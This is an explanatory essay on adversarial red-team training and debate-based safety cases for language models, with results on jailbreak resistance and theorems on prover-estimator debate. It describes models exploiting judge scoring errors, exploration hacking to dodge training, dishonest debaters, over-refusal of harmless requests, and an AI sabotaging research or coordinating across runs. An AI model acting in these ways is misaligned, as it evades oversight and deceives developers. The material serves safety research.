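AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam in every test except GCG. On this model, it reduced compliance with harmless requests in WildJailbreak only from 100% to 94.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so some of the added safety there may come from refusing too many requests.

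### From the bound to a trained model

None of these results shows that exploitability is small, because the worst-prompt bound concerns the best possible attacker and training uses a limited one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the defender's rate of harmless answers during training stabilised near 100%. Yet an attack program that plans over several turns succeeded 80% of the time against their trained Qwen2.5-7B, down from 88% before training. Each game in training had only one prompt and one answer, so even an exact equilibrium of that game would guarantee nothing about longer conversations.

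The AdvGame results show a similar limitation. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of the test requests, but GCG, which can produce unreadable text, succeeded on 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues explain that they designed the defence only for attacks in natural language.

Training against an attacker that adapts still helps. Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed collection of attacks. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training but did worse on new prompts. On WildJailbreak, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers 74.2% of the time with neither kind of training, 50.5% after training on the fixed attacks, and 37.2% after Self-RedTeam.

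The bound also requires a judge that recognises every unsafe answer. Random errors do little damage. If the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers of every kind, a measured exploitability of 0.001 means the true value is about 0.0011. Systematic errors are much worse, because a defender could give an unsafe answer that the judge always accepts and still have a measured exploitability of zero.

Paulus and colleagues found signs of this problem when they changed their judge from picking the better of two answers to scoring each answer separately. The rewards during training looked better, but the success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit errors in the scores.

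Testing with a different judge can reveal some of these errors. Liu and colleagues did this and found that most of the improvement remained. Wen and colleagues mainly used the same judge for training and testing, but they also compared its verdicts with another model's.

The KL penalty can leave some unsafe answers even at an exact equilibrium. AdvGame uses a penalty weight of 0.1. Under its assumptions about the judge, if the judge picks a safe answer over an unsafe one with odds of k to 1, the equilibrium divides the reference model's odds of giving the unsafe answer by k^10. If the judge picks the safe answer 90% of the time, k is 9 and the odds fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion. But if the judge picks it only 55% of the time, they fall by a factor of about 7. If the reference model gave the unsafe answer half the time, the trained model would give it about 12% of the time.

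Finally, the tests measure averages over the prompts researchers tried, whereas exploitability depends on the single worst prompt. Suppose a defender always gives unsafe answers to one in 10,000 prompts and safe answers to the rest. Its average rate of unsafe answers is 0.01%, but its exploitability is 100%. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

Attack programs search for such prompts, but their success rates are averages over requests. A success rate of 7% could mean that a few requests have a wording that always works, or that many have a wording that works occasionally. A developer could distinguish these cases by resending the most successful prompts many times and recording how often each gets an unsafe answer. The highest rate, confirmed on fresh answers, would be a lower bound on the defender's exploitability.

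## Debate training and the claim of approximate equilibrium

Training a model against an attacker works only if the judge can recognise an unsafe answer. Researchers designed debate training for questions that the judge can't answer alone, such as whether a long research paper is correct. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and the judge decides only which argued better. A safety argument published in 2025 relies on debate training and explicitly requires the two systems to reach an approximate equilibrium.

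### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum because each model can win only at the other's expense. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

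Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are below a billion. One debater, Alice, gives a total and a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong but the two counts add up to it, at least one count must be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to add counts and test one number, although the answer depends on a billion numbers.

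Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a proposed answer and its justification can settle questions in NP, which most computer scientists think is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues treat these results as analogies, because no realistic model plays optimally.

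The case for safety starts from the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. They add that training must be stable near the equilibrium. Otherwise the models might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Their list of claims doesn't include the step connecting these two hopes, that debaters in an approximate equilibrium are also honest.

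Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them correct, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, and 59.4% of the time with six random pixels. The debaters chose their pixels using a search that had full access to the judge, so the experiment tested whether the honest debater wins under strong play, not whether training makes debaters honest.

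### A safety case with four claims

In a safety case, a developer gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a somewhat superhuman system that does AI research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. They argue for four key claims.

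1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit during use, because training continues.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

Key claim 1 is the premise that training produced a small incentive gap. Key claim 2 combines the safety argument's other two premises, which are that a small gap means behaviour is close to equilibrium and that equilibrium behaviour is safe.

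The equilibrium in key claim 1 is between whole policies, not the moves in a single debate. "Global" rules out a merely local equilibrium, in which no small change to a model's weights helps but a larger change would. Buhl and colleagues support the claim with three subclaims: efficient models can play such an equilibrium, training has reached a local equilibrium, and the local equilibrium is an approximate global one. The last three rows of the table break down the third subclaim.

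| What the developer must show | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof, which depends on the rules of the debate |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | More training brings little extra reward, and the outputs look roughly reasonable |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | A result for games small enough to write out as tables, which debate is not |
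| If training stops elsewhere, the main cause is exploration hacking | None. Buhl and colleagues call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the box blank |
| Exploration hacking has not happened | "Exploration guarantees", which they did not know how to obtain |

The hunch matters because training can also get stuck for ordinary reasons. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good evidence against this. They also assume that the system isn't capable enough to manipulate how training changes its weights. They don't think a strong argument of this kind was possible with the techniques of 2025, and they present the sketch as a way to find what is missing.

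### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the strategies that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. The true incentive gap can then be much larger than the measured one.

For example, suppose Alice's answers contain the same kind of flaw in 10% of debates, and Bob could raise his payoff in those debates from 0 to 1 by pointing it out. His true gap is then at least 0.1. If he never mentions the flaw, his rewards level off and his measured gap may be close to zero. Alice and Bob usually start as copies of one model, so it is possible that neither will ever point out this flaw in the other's answers. KataGo's self-play missed the weakness in its ring-shaped groups by accident, whereas here the model prevents training from finding the weakness.

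As one test, Buhl and colleagues propose training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall significantly, they would count that as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. The game is zero-sum, so any fall in her reward is a gain for Bob and gives a lower bound on his incentive gap, as a trained exploiter does in poker. But Bob might keep avoiding the same arguments during the extra training. The test also can't detect an Alice who loses on purpose, because training Bob further may not lower her reward. To detect that, the developer would have to train Alice while keeping Bob fixed.

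They also suggest estimating how much reward a debater should be able to find by taking the best of several attempts by a trusted model. Other ideas include examining a model's internal workings for signs that it is avoiding something, and testing the countermeasures on models deliberately built to hack exploration.

A critic commenting on the forum version of the sketch, posted by UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), thinks this gap contains most of the alignment problem. A model might know a password that a judge could check but that no amount of trial and error would find. A guarantee for all cases would require getting the model to reveal it, which the critic considers almost as hard as aligning the model in the first place. The critic also expects debaters to keep improving for as long as training continues, so a developer would never see the rewards level off. Buhl and colleagues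 respond to the general worry by pointing out that "is the model forgoing reward?" is a clearer question than "is the model scheming?". A clearer question helps researchers study the problem, but it can still be very hard to answer, and the critic's objection is about that difficulty. Both sides think progress on less demanding cases is possible.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Key claim 2 requires debate to reach the same answers as a much longer process, in which the debaters would make every possible argument and the judge would consider them all. The main known obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with human debaters. In this problem, a dishonest debater makes a flawed argument, but neither debater can find the flaw with the computing power available.

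Suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a fast standard test that the number isn't prime, so they know that one of her ten claims is false. But to find out which one, they would have to factor the number, which common encryption methods assume nobody can do. Under the original rules, Bob has to choose a range to challenge. If all ten look equally likely to him, he picks the wrong one 90% of the time, and his chances get worse each time Alice splits a range again.

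Bob therefore usually loses even though he knows Alice is wrong. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator.

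1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
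4. The protocol draws true or false for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out what this implies for the original claim. If the results are on average higher or lower than Bob's earlier probability, and Alice named the right direction, she gains the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses it. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces Bob's probabilities.

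In the example with the large number, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Bob has given each of her subclaims a 90% probability of being true, which matches the uncertainty they both have. If the judge checked a subclaim next, Alice could bet that 90% was too low, but she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero.

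Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed Alice, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't reliably distinguish from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, but the extra amount doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are.

### Stability and the majority vote

An honest Alice must also be able to win. Suppose the number is prime, and she argues for this with the same ten ranges. Bob could claim that one of them contains a factor, again giving each range a probability of 0.1. He is completely wrong about the number but wrong by only 0.1 about each range, so Alice can gain very little by challenging any of them. If she splits a range into ten more, he can reduce his error to 0.01 for each smaller range.

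The stability condition limits how thinly Bob can spread a lie across subclaims. A step of an argument has stability parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × x, however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. Say there are 60 studies of a drug, and 40 of them find that it works. Overturning ten of those 40 removes the majority. If Bob picks the ten at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4, but the conclusion is wrong with probability 1, which is four times as high. He can't make the conclusion wrong every time with a smaller probability of error in each study, so ρ is 4.

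When all ten subclaims must be true, as with the ranges, ρ is 10, because Bob can overturn one at random. An argument with q subclaims can't have a ρ above q, since the probability that at least one answer is wrong is at most q × x. But at ρ = q, the protocol does no better than the original kind of debate when Bob challenges subclaims at random. The protocol helps most when a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and could still hold without several of them.

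An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which give the chance that a subclaim is true assuming that certain others are. Three co-authors who joined later found the error and fixed it by using marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true. Buhl and colleagues require a proof of this kind as evidence for part of key claim 2, so a similar mistake in a real safety case would undermine the whole argument.

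### How small the gap has to be

Theorem 6.2 in the July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper connects the incentive gap to accuracy. Let d be the depth of the debate, which is the number of times that Alice can pick a subclaim, and let s = 1/ρ^(d+1). This is the average payoff that an honest Alice can secure when the conditions below hold. For any small number e, the theorem assumes that:

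- Alice could answer the question and every subclaim correctly, except on a share of questions no larger than e × s;
- her argument is stable with parameter ρ, with exceptions no more common than that;
- the debaters are in an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader and a gap below e × s.

Alice then answers more than 1 − 5e of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when e = 0.01. The table gives the requirements when ρ is 4, as in the majority vote.

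| | Depth 2 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff an honest Alice can secure (s) | 0.0156 | 0.00024 |
| Gap must be below | 0.00016 | 0.0000024 |
| Each condition on Alice's arguments may fail in at most | 1 in 6,400 questions | 1 in 410,000 questions |

With ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, and at depth 5 the gap would have to be below 0.00000001. For comparison, Alice can gain or lose up to 1 in the last round alone.

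The limits are so strict because the rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round. They have to grow so that when an honest Alice catches Bob in an inconsistency, she gains more than he took from her in earlier rounds. But the reward for her opening answer, which is what the developer cares about, is then only a tiny part of the total. The bound on actions that lower a player's reward applies here too. Answering wrongly lowers Alice's reward by at most about s, so a gap larger than s would allow her to be wrong every time.

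The proof takes four steps. Let f be the share of questions that Alice answers wrongly.

1. Some Bob that the game allows could hold her average payoff to (1 − f) × s plus a small error, which the theorem sets at e × s.
2. The actual Bob does worse than that one by at most e × s, so her payoff is at most (1 − f + 2e) × s.
3. If she were honest, she would earn at least (1 − 2e) × s against any Bob. The 2e allows for the questions on which one of the conditions fails, each of which could cost her about 1.
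4. Her actual payoff is within e × s of that, so it is at least (1 − 3e) × s. Comparing this with step 2 gives f ≤ 5e.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium because their construction of Bob works only once Alice's strategy is fixed. But step 3 holds against every Bob, so the same proof covers any pair of trained models where neither could gain e × s or more by changing strategy alone. In this game, an ordinary approximate equilibrium therefore guarantees a low error rate if the gap is small enough and the conditions on Alice's arguments hold.

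### Measuring such a gap

Alice's average payoff is evidence of her accuracy. Steps 1 and 2 don't assume that she is close to her best strategy or that her arguments are stable. If Bob's gap is below e × s, her accuracy is at least her payoff divided by s, minus 2e. For example, a payoff of 0.015 at depth 2 would mean an accuracy of at least 94%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer can tell from Alice's payoff whether training has succeeded.

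This makes exploration hacking by Alice less dangerous, since she would earn less by holding back and the developer could see it. If Bob held back, Alice could earn a high payoff with wrong answers. So the proposal to train Bob further with Alice fixed tests the right gap, even though it gives only a lower bound on that gap.

The test would have to detect extremely small gains. If the payoff from a single debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, reducing the standard error of the average to 0.00016 takes about 10 million debates, and reducing it to 0.0000024 takes about 42 billion. Fewer debates would be enough if Bob were rarely uncertain, because the payoffs would then vary less.

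Bob's computing needs also grow quickly. In the proof, his size relative to Alice increases roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. With ρ = 4 and the same e, going from depth 2 to depth 5 multiplies his relative size by about 26,000. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might need much less computation. But the proof constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the correct answers. It therefore supports the claim that efficient models exist, but not that training will find them.

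Regret minimisation, the method used to solve limit hold'em, is difficult to apply to debate because debate has so many possible strategies. In 2023, Xinyi Chen and co-authors looked for efficient learning algorithms for games like debate, which have exponentially many strategies but in which a judge can quickly decide the outcome for any pair. Even an efficient algorithm may need a very long time to reach the gaps above. If the gap after t rounds of training were 1/√t, reaching 0.00016 would take about 41 million rounds, and reaching 0.0000024 would take about 170 billion.

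Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate and found no reliable improvement. They started both the prover and the estimator from a 1-billion-parameter model, trained them on questions about long texts, and used larger models as the judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear learning. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

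Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small size of the models isn't the only cause. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, since they also list shallow debates, noisy rewards and limited computing power among its limitations. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities rather than to maximise its payoff, so the models weren't playing quite the game in the theorem. But the prover's results illustrate a problem with using a flat reward curve as evidence of convergence. The prover's reward never rose steadily, and the prover barely changed from the original model. A developer would need to look at the debates to see that it had learned almost nothing.

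### Questions without a stable argument

Many true answers may have no stable argument that Alice can find. For example, a long mathematical proof usually depends on every step. Buhl and colleagues provide no evidence for stability, but they argue that instability would make the system less useful but not less safe, because the protocol would return no answer to such questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average payoff low whether or not her arguments are stable. They suggest that debaters could handle mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for less precise claims.

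This reply holds for incentives, since training wouldn't reward Alice for unstable arguments that are false. It doesn't extend the 95% accuracy guarantee, which requires stable arguments on nearly all questions. The 2026 protocol also makes Alice answer yes or no, with no option to decline. A developer would see a problem only in her average payoff, and couldn't tell from that which answers to distrust.

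In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the earlier version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open how often that is the case. In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original challenge was to distinguish honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agreed with her and said his team wanted to run more experiments with human debaters.

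The theorem also assumes that the human judge's answers are correct. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but systematic ones would not. For instance, a debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks right to a judge who sees only that one. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

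### Why the argument covers only low-stakes use

Even if every condition holds, the theorem limits only the average error rate over the questions used in training. Alice could get an entire category of questions wrong if it made up less than 5% of the total. If people later asked mostly questions from that category, most of her answers would be wrong.

Buhl and colleagues therefore rely on continued training to correct the system when the questions change. The system will make some mistakes before training corrects it, so they restrict the argument to settings in which a few mistakes can do little damage. In their example, the system works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A separate version of the model debates the paper several times, and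 the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that the system chooses its mistakes to do as much harm as possible. The developers then have to show that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the system could get away with in one run. If a run consists of 1,000 actions and the error rate is 5%, it contains 50 bad actions on average. But the same rate is consistent with 19 flawless runs followed by one in which every action is bad. An average is therefore not enough to limit the number of bad actions in a single run, and the developers would also need evidence about how the errors cluster. Buhl and colleagues propose using a probability distribution over the error rate, and warn that the system might coordinate across runs because they use the same underlying model.

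In high-stakes settings, where a single action might be catastrophic, they accept that key claims 3 and 4 both fail, because the developers couldn't wait for training to correct a mistake and a low error rate would no longer prevent disaster. One of their suggestions is to debate many candidate actions before the system takes any, which might reduce the error rate further but would not eliminate the problem.
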